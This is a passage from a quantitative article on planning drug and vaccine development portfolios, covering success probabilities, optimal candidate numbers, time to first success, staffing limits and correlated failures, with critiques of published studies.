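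Bandara and colleagues' treatment of malaria vaccines has the same problem. The 39 candidates in development yield 0.41 expected launches, and they calculate that adding 144 pre-clinical candidates, costing $3.3 billion, would raise expected launches to one. If all the candidates fail independently, this would raise the chance of at least one vaccine from between 34% and 41% to about two thirds. The starting figure depends on how the 0.41 is divided among the 39 candidates. A 90% chance would take between 430 and 460 candidates beyond the original 39, costing about $10 billion.

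The expected count still helps a funder budget for factories and regulatory reviews. For an emergency, the Center for Global Development's *COVID 19 Vaccine Predictions* instead plots the projected probability that at least one vaccine is approved.

### A target of one vaccine per disease

Gouglas, Thanh Le and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases*, looked for the cheapest portfolio that would yield at least one vaccine for each of 11 diseases, including Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah and Zika. Several of the researchers worked for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a fund set up in 2016 to pay for such vaccines. They aimed for the end of Phase 2a, the early part of Phase 2, because large trials of whether these vaccines prevent disease are almost impossible without an outbreak.

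A literature search and a survey of developers identified 224 vaccine candidates, of which 194 were pre-clinical, 24 were in Phase 1 and six were in Phase 2. Taking one vaccine from pre-clinical work to the end of Phase 2a costs $31–68 million if nothing fails. Allowing for failures, an estimated 11 to 21 pre-clinical candidates are needed per disease for one to get that far, at a cost of $319–469 million.

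In the pessimistic scenario, which needs more candidates, Gouglas and colleagues combine low success rates with the low costs of developers that have never licensed a vaccine. In the optimistic scenario, they combine high success rates with the high costs of experienced developers. They admit that the evidence linking experience to success is thin. With these pairings, the portfolio for all the diseases costs $2.8–3.7 billion. It would cost $1.6 billion with low costs and high success rates, and $6.8 billion with high costs and low success rates.

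Each of the 10,000 runs in their simulation draws a success rate for each phase from a range based on published estimates (22% to 79% for Phase 2). It then multiplies the number of candidates by that rate and rounds down. So the model varies the success rate but doesn't draw a pass or fail for each candidate.

The published interval for candidates entering Phase 1 is narrower than independent failures would produce. Of 21 pre-clinical candidates in the pessimistic scenario, 8 to 11 enter Phase 1 in 95% of runs. If each candidate passed or failed independently, with the lowest pass rate of 41%, chance alone would produce a range of 4 to 13.

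The effect is easiest to see in Phase 2, where Gouglas and colleagues calculate that five candidates are enough in the pessimistic scenario. Even at the lowest success rate, 22%, the expected number of successes is 5 × 0.22 = 1.1, so the model's result is always at least one success. But if the candidates fail independently, the chance that all five fail at that rate is 0.78⁵, or 29%.

A portfolio that starts with 21 pre-clinical candidates does worse still at the lowest success rates. Each candidate has a 4.5% chance (0.41 × 0.50 × 0.22) of reaching the end of Phase 2a, so the chance that at least one does is 62%. Raising that to 95% would take 65 candidates and, if costs rise in proportion, about $1 billion instead of $319 million.

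That is the worst case, and most runs use higher rates. Gouglas and colleagues drew the rates from triangular distributions. If each distribution runs from the lowest to the highest published rate and peaks at the lowest, the results match the pessimistic scenario's requirements of 21 pre-clinical, 10 Phase 1 or 5 Phase 2 candidates. When each candidate passes or fails at random at those rates, the 21 pre-clinical candidates have about a 90% chance of at least one success.

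This is a respectable figure for one disease, but the aim was a vaccine for each. The target had already been met for Ebola, which left ten diseases. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of success in all ten would be 35%. For a 90% chance of success in all ten, a funder needs about a 99% chance for each.

Gouglas and colleagues write in places that a large enough pipeline would "guarantee" a vaccine, but acknowledge a small chance that their portfolios would fail. They suggest that wider confidence intervals would make success more certain. Wider intervals would protect against low success rates, but not against bad luck when the rate is known, as the example of the five Phase 2 candidates shows.

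Keeping only whole numbers can also make a small pipeline seem certain to fail. For the six pre-clinical SARS candidates, the model's central result is zero successes in both scenarios, but even at the lowest rates, six candidates have a 24% chance of producing at least one success.

### How many candidates are worth paying for

A target of 90% or 95% is arbitrary unless it reflects what a success is worth. Ding and Eliashberg replace the target with a comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose there is only one stage, each candidate costs c, and the first success is worth V while further successes add nothing. The expected profit from n candidates is

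V × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] − nc.

The nth candidate matters only if the other n − 1 all fail and it succeeds, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × V. The planner should keep adding candidates as long as this is more than c. Treating n as continuous and setting the slope of the profit to zero gives Ding and Eliashberg's formula for the best number:

n* = ln[−c / (V ln(1 − p))] / ln(1 − p).

The answer is rarely a whole number, so the planner has to compare the whole numbers on either side. For p = 0.1 (illustrative):

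| Value of a success, in candidate costs | Best number of candidates | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 7 | 52% |
| 100 | 22 | 90% |
| 200 | 29 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44 | 99% |

These portfolio sizes are the same as those for the fixed targets, so each target implies a value for success. At the optimum, the remaining chance of failure is roughly c/(pV), the average cost of producing one success divided by the value of a success. A 90% target therefore makes sense if a success is worth about ten times its average cost, and a 99% target if it is worth about a hundred times.

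The best number also depends on p, but it doesn't simply fall as candidates get better. If a success is worth 100 times the cost of a candidate, the results are as follows (illustrative):

| Chance of success, each | Best number of candidates | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 35 | 51% |
| 2.7% | 37 | 64% |
| 5% | 32 | 81% |
| 10% | 22 | 90% |
| 20% | 14 | 96% |
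| 50% | 6 | 98% |

When each candidate's chance of success, p, is below 1%, even the first candidate costs more than it brings in on average. Just above 1%, each candidate is worth having and rarely duplicates another's success, so the best number of candidates rises quickly with p, peaking when p is about 2.7%. At higher values of p, a few candidates are enough to make success likely, and adding more would mostly produce unneeded successes.

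The optimal number of candidates differs most from the number needed to meet a fixed target when p, each candidate's chance of success, is low. At p = 2%, a 90% chance of at least one success requires 114 candidates, while a planner who weighs costs would stop at 35 and accept an even chance that all of them fail. The number needed for the 90% target grows without limit as p falls further.

Ding and Eliashberg also show that a second candidate is never worth funding if it costs more than a quarter of the value of a success. The second candidate adds p(1 − p)V to the expected value, and p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2.

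### The best number at each stage

With several stages, the planner can also drop surplus candidates that pass a gate. Ding and Eliashberg therefore work backwards, first finding the best number of candidates for the last stage, then using the resulting expected profit to find the best number for the stage before it.

In the running example, suppose each candidate costs one unit per year and a success is worth 260 units. The average cost of a candidate is 2.6 units, so the ratio of value to cost is again 100 and about 22 candidates are worth starting. On average, between four and five of them will reach stage 3. A candidate in that stage costs 3 units and has a 50% chance of success, so the sixth adds an expected 260 × 0.5⁶ = 4.1 units and the seventh only 2.0. If seven or more candidates pass the second gate, which happens about 13% of the time, the planner should continue with only six.

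Paying for one stage at a time makes weaker opportunities worth pursuing. In one of Ding and Eliashberg's examples, a project costs $10 million and has a 36% chance of success. If the company must pay everything in advance, a success has to be worth at least $27.8 million. Suppose instead that the project has two stages, each with a 60% chance of success. If the company pays $4 million for the first stage and $6 million for the second only if the first succeeds, the minimum falls to $21.1 million.

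The number of candidates to run at each stage depends on the stages' costs and risks. When an early stage is cheap and removes most of the uncertainty, it is best to start many candidates and continue with one. When it is cheap but nearly every candidate passes, the early stages should have about the same number of candidates. For Alzheimer's drugs, Ding and Eliashberg assume that 90% of candidates pass Phase 1, and they calculate that the leading firm should run 20 in Phase 1, 19 in Phase 2 and 7 in Phase 3.

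That firm actually had one candidate in each of the first two phases. For high cholesterol the calculated numbers were 16, 10 and 4, and the leading firm again had one. Gaps this large are as much a reason to question the model as the firms. Ding and Eliashberg mention limited budgets, a shortage of suitable candidates and different views of the market as possible explanations. They also mention that candidates may not fail independently, which makes funding many of them less worthwhile.

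### The HIV vaccine forecast

For an HIV vaccine, Ding and Eliashberg assumed costs of $2 million, $4 million and $13 million per candidate in the three trial phases and success rates of 75%, 48% and 63%, all based on drug industry averages. They then calculated the best pipeline separately for a company and for a public funder.

They estimated that a successful vaccine would bring a company $130 million, given many competitors. For the public funder, they used the present value of all future spending on HIV treatment in the United States, $113.5 billion. That overstates the savings, since a preventive vaccine would not cure people already infected, but it also leaves out the value of the lives saved.

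| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 5 | 5 | 2 | 70% |
| Public funder | 34 | 25 | 9 | 99.97% |

The public funder's figure of 99.97% comes from Ding and Eliashberg. The company's figure of 70% follows from their inputs if the company starts five candidates and takes at most two into Phase 3.

A success is worth nearly 900 times as much to the public funder, but the funder's best number of Phase 1 candidates is only about seven times as large, because that number grows with the logarithm of the value. Ding and Eliashberg take this slow growth as a sign that the results are robust. Doubling the public benefit from $100 billion to $200 billion raises the number of Phase 1 candidates only from 33 to 36.

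The results are much more sensitive to the success rates. If the Phase 2 rate is 20% instead of 48%, the public funder should start 77 candidates instead of 34. If the Phase 3 rate is 30% instead of 63%, it should start 65. The same changes move the company's number of Phase 1 candidates only to six and four, respectively, because a success is worth too little to the company to justify many more attempts.

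The success rates Ding and Eliashberg used proved far too high. By 2020 there was still no HIV vaccine, and the version of the Portfolio-to-Impact model that Gunn and colleagues used put HIV, tuberculosis and malaria vaccines in a separate "unprecedented" category. Success rates in that category are 50% in Phase 1, 5% in Phase 2 and 40% in Phase 3, so a candidate entering Phase 1 has a 1% chance of passing all three, compared with 23% in Ding and Eliashberg's calculation. At the lower rates, the public funder's 34 candidates would have a 29% chance of producing a vaccine, and the funder would need 230 candidates for a 90% chance, even if they all failed independently.

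## When the first success arrives

In the running example, 22 candidates give a 90% chance of at least one success. The time to the first success depends on when the candidates start and how long each one takes.

### One at a time, all at once or a few a year

Suppose a laboratory works on one candidate at a time and starts another whenever one fails. The average wait of 26 years for a success then consists of nine failures lasting 2.22 years each and one success lasting six years.

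If the laboratory instead starts 22 candidates on the same day and the stage durations are fixed, it has a 90% chance of a success at the end of year 6 and no chance before or after. The plan takes 22 × 2.6 ≈ 57 candidate-years of work on average, more than twice as much as the sequential plan. The load is also very uneven, with staff needed for 22 candidates in the first year, about 11 in each of the next two years and four or five in each of the last three.

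Starting candidates steadily avoids this peak. Suppose new candidates start at random moments, two a year on average. One in ten succeeds, so from year 6 onwards successes arrive at an average rate of 0.2 a year. The average wait from year 6 to the first success is 1/0.2 = 5 years, which puts the expected first success at year 11. If candidates started exactly six months apart, beginning on the first day, the expected first success would be at year 10.5.

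At two starts a year, the laboratory eventually has about five candidates in progress, but takes six years to reach that number. Starting five candidates on the first day and replacing each one that fails brings the expected first success forward to 8.9 years.

The table compares the four plans, with fixed stage durations (illustrative):

| Plan | Candidates in progress | 50% chance of a success by | 90% chance by | Average date |
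| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 1 | Year 19 | Year 54 | Year 26 |
| Two random starts a year | Rising to about 5 | Year 9.5 | Year 17.5 | Year 11 |
| Five places, always full | 5 | Year 7 | Year 14 | Year 8.9 |
| 22 at once | 22, falling to 4 or 5 | Year 6 | Year 6 | Infinite |

The average for the last plan is infinite because it has a 10% chance of never producing a success.

### The chance of a success by a given date

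When durations vary, the successes in a portfolio arrive at different times. Let F(t) be the chance that a successful candidate takes no longer than t years. A new candidate then has a probability of pF(t) of having succeeded by date t, and this takes the place of p in the at-least-one probability. For n independent candidates that start together, the chance of a success by date t is

1 − (1 − pF(t))ⁿ.

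F(t) eventually reaches 1, and the expression becomes the ordinary probability of at least one success. If the candidates start at different dates, each contributes its own factor, with t replaced by the time since that candidate started.

With exponential stages, 58.9% of successes in the running example take six years or less, so pF(6) is 0.0589. For 22 candidates, the chance of a success by year 6 is 1 − 0.9411²², or 74%. The last column of the table below divides each stage into four exponential steps, which makes very short durations rare (illustrative):

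| Years after the start | Fixed durations | Exponential stages | Four steps per stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0% | 38% | 6% |
| 6 | 90% | 74% | 71% |
| 10 | 90% | 86% | 89% |
| Ever | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A portfolio's first success tends to come sooner than a typical success because it is the fastest of the portfolio's successes. With exponential stages, a successful candidate takes six years on average. A portfolio of 22 candidates produces 2.2 successes on average, and if at least one candidate succeeds, the first success arrives after 4.1 years on average.

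Setting the expression equal to a target gives the number of candidates needed for a deadline:

n = ln(1 − target) / ln(1 − pF(t)).

A 90% chance of a first success by year 6 requires ln 0.1 / ln 0.9411 = 37.9, or 38 candidates instead of 22. With four steps per stage the number is about 41, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters at this deadline, but it matters a great deal at an early one. A 90% chance by year 3 requires 108 candidates with exponential stages and about 850 with four steps per stage, and it is impossible with fixed durations. Before relying on any such number for a deadline much shorter than the usual time to success, the planner should find out how fast a candidate could possibly finish.

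Steady starts make the shape of the distribution less important, because much of the delay is the wait for a successful candidate to start. If candidates start at random times, averaging two a year, the expected number of successes by date t is m = 0.2 times the area under F up to t, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m). By year 10, that chance is 59% with exponential stages and 55% with fixed durations. The expected time of the first success is about year 10 with exponential stages and year 11 with fixed durations.

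### Expected dates, medians and deadlines

For a portfolio that may fail, the planner can calculate a finite average date of first success by counting only the cases in which something succeeds. That average should be reported with the chance that nothing succeeds, because on its own it can make a better portfolio look worse. Suppose a laboratory has one candidate with a 10% chance of success after exactly two years, then adds the 22 candidates of the running example, with fixed durations. The chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 91%, but the average date of the first success, given that there is one, moves from year 2 to year 5.6.

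The median is a better measure. It is the date by which the chance of a success reaches 50%, with "never" counted as later than any date. In the example just given, adding the 22 candidates improves the median from "never" to year 6.

The median time to first success is sensitive to the number of candidates when the chance of eventual success is close to 50%. For candidates that start together and have exponentially distributed stage durations, the median is 3.7 years with 22 candidates, 6.8 years with ten and 12.8 years with seven. With six candidates there is no median, because the chance of eventual success is only 47%, five percentage points lower than with seven.

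The chance of a success by a deadline changes smoothly as the portfolio grows, and it depends only on candidates that start early enough to succeed in time. A laboratory making two random starts a year will have started about 20 candidates by year 10. With fixed durations, only the eight or so that started in the first four years can have succeeded, so the chance of a success is 55%. If the laboratory had started 20 candidates on the first day, the chance would be 88%. When the deadline is uncertain, the planner can average this chance over the possible dates.

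### Little's law and the number in progress

The figure of about five candidates in progress comes from Little's law, a result in queueing theory:

L = λW.

By Little's law, the average number of items in a system (L) equals the average number that arrive per unit of time (λ) multiplied by the average time each one stays (W). Two starts a year and a mean time to exit of 2.6 years therefore give an average of 5.2 candidates in progress. The law also applies to each stage separately. Two candidates a year enter stage 1 and stay one year, one a year enters stage 2 and stays two years, and 0.4 a year enter stage 3 and stay three years, so the stages hold 2, 2 and 1.2 candidates on average.

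*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof for a period that begins and ends with the system empty. Suppose N candidates pass through a laboratory in T years. The total number of candidate-years is N times the average stay, W. It is also T times the average number in progress, L, because each candidate in progress adds one candidate-year per year. So LT = NW, and dividing by T gives L = (N/T)W. The proof assumes nothing about how the durations vary or which candidate the laboratory works on first.

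A laboratory can also use Little's law to estimate how long candidates stay in the pipeline without following each one until it leaves. If it has 30 candidates in progress on average and starts five a year, they stay for about six years on average. This works only if the pipeline is neither filling up nor emptying over the period.

Planners can also work backwards from a desired output to the staff it requires. In *An Aggregate Capacity Model of the Pharmaceutical Research and Development Process*, Bunch and Park did this for a five-stage drug pipeline with an overall success probability of 11.5%. One launch a year requires 8.7 starts a year and about 15.5 projects in progress. The two projects in the final stage need 30 of the roughly 59 staff.

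These are long-run averages, and a real pipeline may be far from them. Bunch and Park simulated several starting positions. When every project began in the first stage, the pipeline needed few staff at first and more as projects moved into the expensive later stages. When every project began in the last stage, the need for staff started high, dropped sharply, then recovered as new projects moved through. A funder who budgets from the long-run average will have too much money in some years and too little in others.

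### How many projects to start each year

Wiklund, Ytterstad and Miller (2025), in *Project portfolio planning in the pharmaceutical industry*, work out how many new projects a drug company should start each year to reach its revenue goals. They first calculate the probability that a project is in each phase at each date. In the running example with fixed durations, a new candidate is in stage 1 for the first year with probability 1, in stage 2 for the next two years with probability 0.5, and in stage 3 for the following three years with probability 0.2. Multiplying these probabilities by the cost of each phase gives the project's expected spending over time. Summing over all projects, each counted from its own start date, gives the expected number in each phase and the company's expected total cost.

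The probability that a project has launched by a given date is the chance that it passes every phase multiplied by the chance that the phases finish by that date. This product is pF(t). Wiklund and colleagues add these probabilities to get expected launches but do not calculate the chance of at least one launch.

A computer then searches for the best number of starts in each year and disease area. It begins with a plan that meets all the constraints, then randomly adds or removes one project at a time, keeping each change that improves the plan. It sometimes keeps a change that makes the plan worse, mostly early in the search, so that it doesn't settle too soon on a mediocre plan. One constraint limits how fast the number of yearly starts can grow, because a research organisation needs time to expand.

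Their worked example has three disease areas and a horizon of 30 years:

| Disease area | Sum of median phase durations | Chance of launch | Peak yearly sales per drug | Launches required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 years | 16% | $1.5 billion | 12 |
| 2 | 10.5 years | 8% | $5 billion | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 years | 10% | $3 billion | 10 |

For area 3, Wiklund and colleagues print a launch probability of 11%, but their four phase rates multiply to 9.7%.

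The required inflow for area 1 can be estimated by hand. The 13 projects already in development there should produce 4.7 launches, which leaves 7.3 to come from new projects. Each new project has a 16% chance of launching, so 46 are needed. They take nearly ten years on average, so most have to start in the first 20 years, at a little over two a year.

The best plan depends heavily on how the company defines its goal. If it wants the highest total revenue within a budget for the whole period, it should start as many projects as possible early on and increasingly favour area 2, where drugs are slow to develop but sell best. This plan greatly exceeds the yearly budget for long periods. If the company has to reach a revenue target every year at the lowest total cost, it should begin with area 3, which is the fastest, and move to area 2 later. If it has to stay within its yearly budget, it misses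 its revenue target once sales of its current drugs decline.

Wiklund and colleagues acknowledge that their use of expected values is a simplification. The cheapest plan for reaching the average revenue target has 12.0 expected launches in area 1, exactly the required minimum, but the chance of getting 12 or more is only a little over 50% if projects fail independently. A company that really needs 12 launches has to start more projects than this plan includes.

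### When staff are limited

In practice, candidates compete for the same staff, but the model so far assumes that each one's pace doesn't depend on how many others are in progress. In the running example, where a candidate spends an average of 2.6 years in progress, a laboratory with staff for five candidates at a time can sustain 5/2.6 ≈ 1.9 starts a year. If it starts more, candidates have to wait, or each one gets fewer people and takes longer.

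Suppose this laboratory starts 22 candidates at once anyway and shares its staff among them, and a candidate with half its normal staff takes twice as long. Stage 1 contains 22 candidate-years of work, so it takes 4.4 years. About 11 candidates then need two years of work each, so Stage 2 takes another 4.4 years. Stage 3 takes its normal three years because only four or five candidates are left. The laboratory gets its 90% chance of a success, but only after about 12 years. If it had worked on five candidates at a time and replaced the failures, it would have had a more than 50% chance of a success by year 7 and an 85% chance by year 12.

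Viswanadham and Narahari (2001), in *Queueing network modelling and lead time compression of pharmaceutical drug development*, simulated drug projects that wait for specialist teams and sometimes return to an earlier team for more work. Starting a project every 10 months instead of every 12 raised the mean development time from 13.68 to 14.04 years. Changing the rule teams use to choose their next project reduced the mean from 13.68 to 11.63 years with the same staff.

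The direction of both effects is plausible, but their size is doubtful. The model is described as having one team per stage. The initial discovery team needs 36 months per project, but a new project arrives every 12 months, so the team would fall further behind every year. The simulation must therefore have differed from the description.

Hiring more people does not necessarily solve the problem. Yu (2012), in *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline*, modelled the work before pre-clinical development. Projects pass three gates with probabilities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.85. When a project ends, its chemists and biologists move to other projects. As in the example above, a project with half its staff takes twice as long. Output peaked at about 36 scientists, who produced an average of 0.86 pre-clinical candidates a year.

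This optimum follows almost directly from one of Yu's assumptions. He supposes that scientists spend 75% of their time on projects in a group of 20 and 50% in a group of 40, because larger groups need more meetings and reports. On his curve, 20 people do the work of 15 full-time scientists, 38 people do the work of 20, and 60 people do the work of only 15. The peak at 38 people comes from this curve, not from simulating projects. Yu offers the two percentages as a possible starting point, not as measurements. When he assumed that efficiency falls to 75% only at 100 people, a group of 80 produced about two candidates a year.

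Pessoa, Naess and colleagues (2025, *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution*) simulated early oil and gas research and found the best results with project teams of four to five people. Yu's optimum is for a department that runs several projects. Neither result gives a reliable number for another field, but both suggest that the time per stage depends on the size of the organisation.

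Yu recommends setting up separate groups instead of enlarging one. He estimates that a company needs 12 or 13 groups of 36 scientists to launch one drug a year, because about 11 compounds have to enter human trials for each launch. His estimate omits the last step before those trials, which 69% of candidates pass according to the success rates he uses. Including that step raises the number to 18 or 19 groups.

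Speeding up the most advanced projects can also reduce output, which fell by a third when late projects could always take staff from earlier ones, even if that meant ending the earlier ones. Yu accepts that this may be worthwhile when a company needs one result quickly. A planner with a near deadline is in that position, since early projects would finish too late to count.

Successes in Yu's simulation also came irregularly. A group of 20 scientists averaged 0.6 candidates a year, ranging from zero to three, and a group of 80 averaged about two, ranging from zero to nine. He attributes the variation to projects moving at different speeds as they compete for staff. Chance alone could explain the small group's range but probably not the large group's, because independent successes averaging two a year would produce nine or more only about once in 4,200 years.

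Even without competition for staff, long gaps are normal when successes are rare. In the running example with two random starts a year, a success comes every five years on average, but 14% of the gaps between successes last more than ten years. A decade without a success is therefore only weak evidence that the candidates have become worse.

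## What shared causes of failure do to the numbers

All the portfolio sizes so far assume that candidates fail independently. Lo and Siah argue that this rarely holds for drugs, because drugs that work in similar ways tend to have similar trial results. *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* (Conter and Ion, 2025) reports that drug programmes increasingly cluster around the same biological targets. If a single shared cause can make many candidates fail at once, 22 candidates with a 10% chance each give less than a 90% chance of at least one success.

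Correlation doesn't change the expected number of successes, because expected values add whether or not the candidates are related. Suppose all 22 candidates either succeed together, with probability 0.1, or fail together. The expected number of successes is still 0.1 × 22 = 2.2, but the chance of at least one success is only 10%, the same as for a single candidate. A model that reports only expected launches, such as the Portfolio-to-Impact spreadsheet, therefore gives the same result at any correlation.

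### A success probability that is itself uncertain

Suppose a planner knew every fact that the candidates have in common, such as whether the biological theory behind them is right. Given those facts, each candidate would have some success probability P, and the candidates would fail independently. The planner doesn't know the facts, so P is uncertain, and its average is the familiar p. The at-least-one probability is then

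1 − E[(1 − P)ⁿ],

where E means the average over the possible values of P.

For example, suppose P is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, which keeps the average at 0.1. With 22 candidates, the chance that all fail is 32.4% if P is 0.05 and 2.8% if P is 0.15. The average is 17.6%, so the chance of at least one success is 82%. If P were certain to be 0.1, the chance that all fail would be 9.8%. Lowering P from 0.1 to 0.05 raises that chance by 22.6 percentage points, while raising P to 0.15 reduces it by only seven, because it was already low.

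The same thing happens for any uncertain P and any portfolio of two or more candidates. The curve (1 − P)ⁿ is steep when P is small and flat when P is large, so by Jensen's inequality its average is higher than its value at the average P.

The spread of P also determines the pairwise correlation. Two candidates both succeed with probability E[P²], which exceeds p² by the variance of P. Dividing by the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome gives

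ρ = Var(P) / [p(1 − p)].

In the example, ρ is 0.0025/0.09, or about 0.03. This small correlation is enough to reduce the portfolio's chance from 90% to 82%.

If two candidates each have probability p of success and their outcomes have correlation ρ, one candidate's success raises the other's chance from p to p + ρ(1 − p), and its failure lowers that chance to p(1 − ρ). At p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, a success raises the other candidate's chance to 28% and a failure lowers it to 8%, so early failures should change a planner's estimates.

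As the portfolio grows, (1 − P)ⁿ shrinks to zero whenever P is above zero. If P is exactly zero, it stays at 1 however many candidates there are. The at-least-one probability therefore approaches a ceiling of

1 − Pr(P = 0).

The ceiling on a portfolio's chance of success depends only on the chance that the whole approach is impossible. Adding candidates of the same kind can bring the portfolio closer to that ceiling but not above it.

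### An obstacle that stops every candidate

The simplest model has a single obstacle. In the running example, suppose that with probability 0.5 an unknown fact defeats every candidate, and that otherwise each candidate succeeds independently with probability 0.2. A single candidate still has a 10% chance. For the portfolio, the at-least-one probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) (illustrative):

| Candidates | Chance if independent | Chance with the obstacle |
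| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 41% | 33.6% |
| 10 | 65% | 44.6% |
| 22 | 90% | 49.6% |
| 44 | 99% | 50.0% |

The chance of success never exceeds 50%, however many candidates there are. The first ten candidates provide most of that chance, and going from 22 to 44 adds less than half a percentage point.

The pairwise correlation in this example is only 0.11. If the obstacle has a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and each candidate succeeds with probability 0.111 when it is absent, the correlation is about 0.01. Even so, 22 candidates have only an 83% chance of at least one success, and no portfolio can exceed 90%. A planner would need a very large set of past projects to detect a correlation of 0.01, so not finding one in the records is weak evidence against such a ceiling.

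The obstacle also distorts the expected date of success. Suppose a laboratory starts two candidates a year at random times, with fixed stage durations. If the obstacle is absent, successes arrive twice as often as in the original example, and the first one comes in year 8.5 on average instead of year 11. If the obstacle is present, no candidate succeeds. The average date of the first success is therefore earlier among histories that contain one, but the overall chance of a success by year 10 falls from 55% to 40%.

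Candidates with different weaknesses raise the ceiling. Suppose the laboratory divides its 22 candidates into two groups of 11, and each group faces its own independent obstacle. The ceiling rises to 75% and the chance of a success to 70%. With four groups, the ceiling is 94%, the chance of a success with 22 candidates is 82%, and 38 candidates are enough to raise that chance to 90%. These figures assume that candidates in the new groups are as good as those in the first. The laboratory gains less if it has to accept much weaker candidates to get different ones.

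Real obstacles may reduce the chance of success without eliminating it. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of success in the bad case and a 19% chance in the good case. The chance of at least one success no longer has a ceiling below 100%, but it is only 59% with 22 candidates, and reaching 90% requires 161. A planner with a few dozen failures on record cannot tell a 1% success rate from zero, and so cannot tell whether a 90% target is expensive or impossible.

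### A continuous range of success probabilities

Often there is no single obstacle, and the planner is just unsure how hard the problem is. The usual model for this is the beta-binomial, in which P follows a beta distribution between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. The average of P is a/(a + b), and the pairwise correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). If the average is p = 0.1 and the correlation is 0.2, then a is 0.4 and b is 3.6.

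The chance that all n candidates fail is then a product of n fractions:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next candidate fails, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors creep towards 1, because a long run of failures makes a low P more likely. For the running example, the formula gives these results (illustrative):

| Pairwise correlation | Chance with 22 candidates | Needed for 50% | Needed for 90% | Needed for 95% |
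| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 79% | 8 | 42 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 10 | 96 | 217 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 16 | about 1,040 | about 5,900 |

Shared causes of failure add few candidates to the number needed for an even chance of success, but high targets require impractically many. At a correlation of 0.05, the chance that P is below 1% is only about 2%. At 0.2 it is 29%, and in most of those cases even 100 candidates would all fail. If candidates fail independently, adding about seven more halves the remaining chance of failure. At a correlation of 0.2, the laboratory needs nearly six times as many candidates as it already has to halve that chance.

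A planner with a fixed target has to start more candidates when their outcomes are correlated, but one who weighs costs does better to start fewer and accept a larger chance of failure. Suppose, as before, that a success is worth 100 times the cost of a candidate. The best number to start is 22 if candidates are independent, and it is still 22 at a correlation of 0.05. It falls to 21 at 0.1, 16 at 0.2, and 11 with the all-or-nothing obstacle.

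Barberio, Becraft and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating vaccine innovation for emerging infectious diseases via parallel discovery*, give an example in which shared causes of failure change the finances. Ten mRNA vaccines against one pandemic disease each cost $200 million and have a 25% chance of approval. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one approval is 94.4%, and the expected revenue is $3.8 billion against costs of $2 billion. They add that if outcomes were correlated, ten candidates would still have a better chance of producing an approved vaccine than one.

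That is true, but the chance of at least one success could still be anywhere between 25% and 94.4%. In the beta-binomial model, a correlation of 0.2 gives a 77% chance and expected revenue of $3.1 billion. The portfolio breaks even at a 50% chance. Since all ten vaccines use the same technology, a shared failure could plausibly push the chance below 50%, and the investment would then lose money on average.

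### Hidden scores and actual outcomes

Financial models usually produce correlated outcomes with a one-factor Gaussian copula. Each candidate i gets a hidden score

Xᵢ = √r × M + √(1 − r) × Zᵢ.

M is a shared factor that affects every candidate, and Zᵢ is the candidate's own luck. M and the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A candidate succeeds if its score exceeds a threshold, which the modeller sets so that this happens with probability p. For p = 0.1 the threshold is 1.28. The parameter r is the correlation between the hidden scores of any two candidates.

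Once M is known, the candidates are independent again, each with success probability

P(M) = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(p) + √r × M] / √(1 − r) ).

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Averaging (1 − P(M))ⁿ over M gives the chance that all n candidates fail, so the copula is another case of the general formula. With r = 0.2 in the running example, P(M) is 7.6% when M is at its average, 2.7% when M is one standard deviation below average and 17.5% when it is one above.

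Copulas are attractive because they can describe the dependence between candidates with few parameters. A portfolio of 25 candidates has 300 pairs, and nobody has the data to estimate a correlation for each. Cayetano, in *Valuing a portfolio of dependent RandD projects*, says copulas became popular because there is too little information to estimate many parameters.

Outcomes are less correlated than the hidden scores, whose correlation is r, because turning a score into a pass or fail discards most of the information in it. At p = 0.1, hidden correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give outcome correlations of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.19. The gap also depends on p. For a gate that half the candidates pass, a hidden correlation of 0.2 gives an outcome correlation of 0.13.

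Confusing hidden correlation with outcome correlation can cause a large error in the required portfolio size. With a hidden correlation of 0.2, 22 candidates have a 74% chance of at least one success, and about 55 are enough for a 90% chance. With an outcome correlation of 0.2, about 1,040 are needed for a 90% chance under the beta-binomial model. A planner who reads "a correlation of 0.2" in a report needs to know which kind it is before using it.

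Even the right kind of correlation doesn't settle the answer. All three models can have p = 0.1 and an outcome correlation of 0.2, but they give different portfolio sizes (illustrative):

| Model | Chance with 22 candidates | Needed for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-or-nothing obstacle (probability 0.64) | 36% | Impossible |
| Beta-binomial | 56% | about 1,040 |
| Gaussian copula (hidden correlation 0.42) | 58% | about 310 |

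The beta-binomial and the copula give nearly the same result at 22 candidates, but differ by a factor of three on the number needed for a 90% chance of success. A large portfolio's chance of failure depends on how likely P is to be very small, which can't be determined from data on pairs of candidates, including their correlation. For a high target, it is more useful for the planner to consider how the whole approach might be wrong than to estimate the correlation to a second decimal place.

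### Correlations judged by experts

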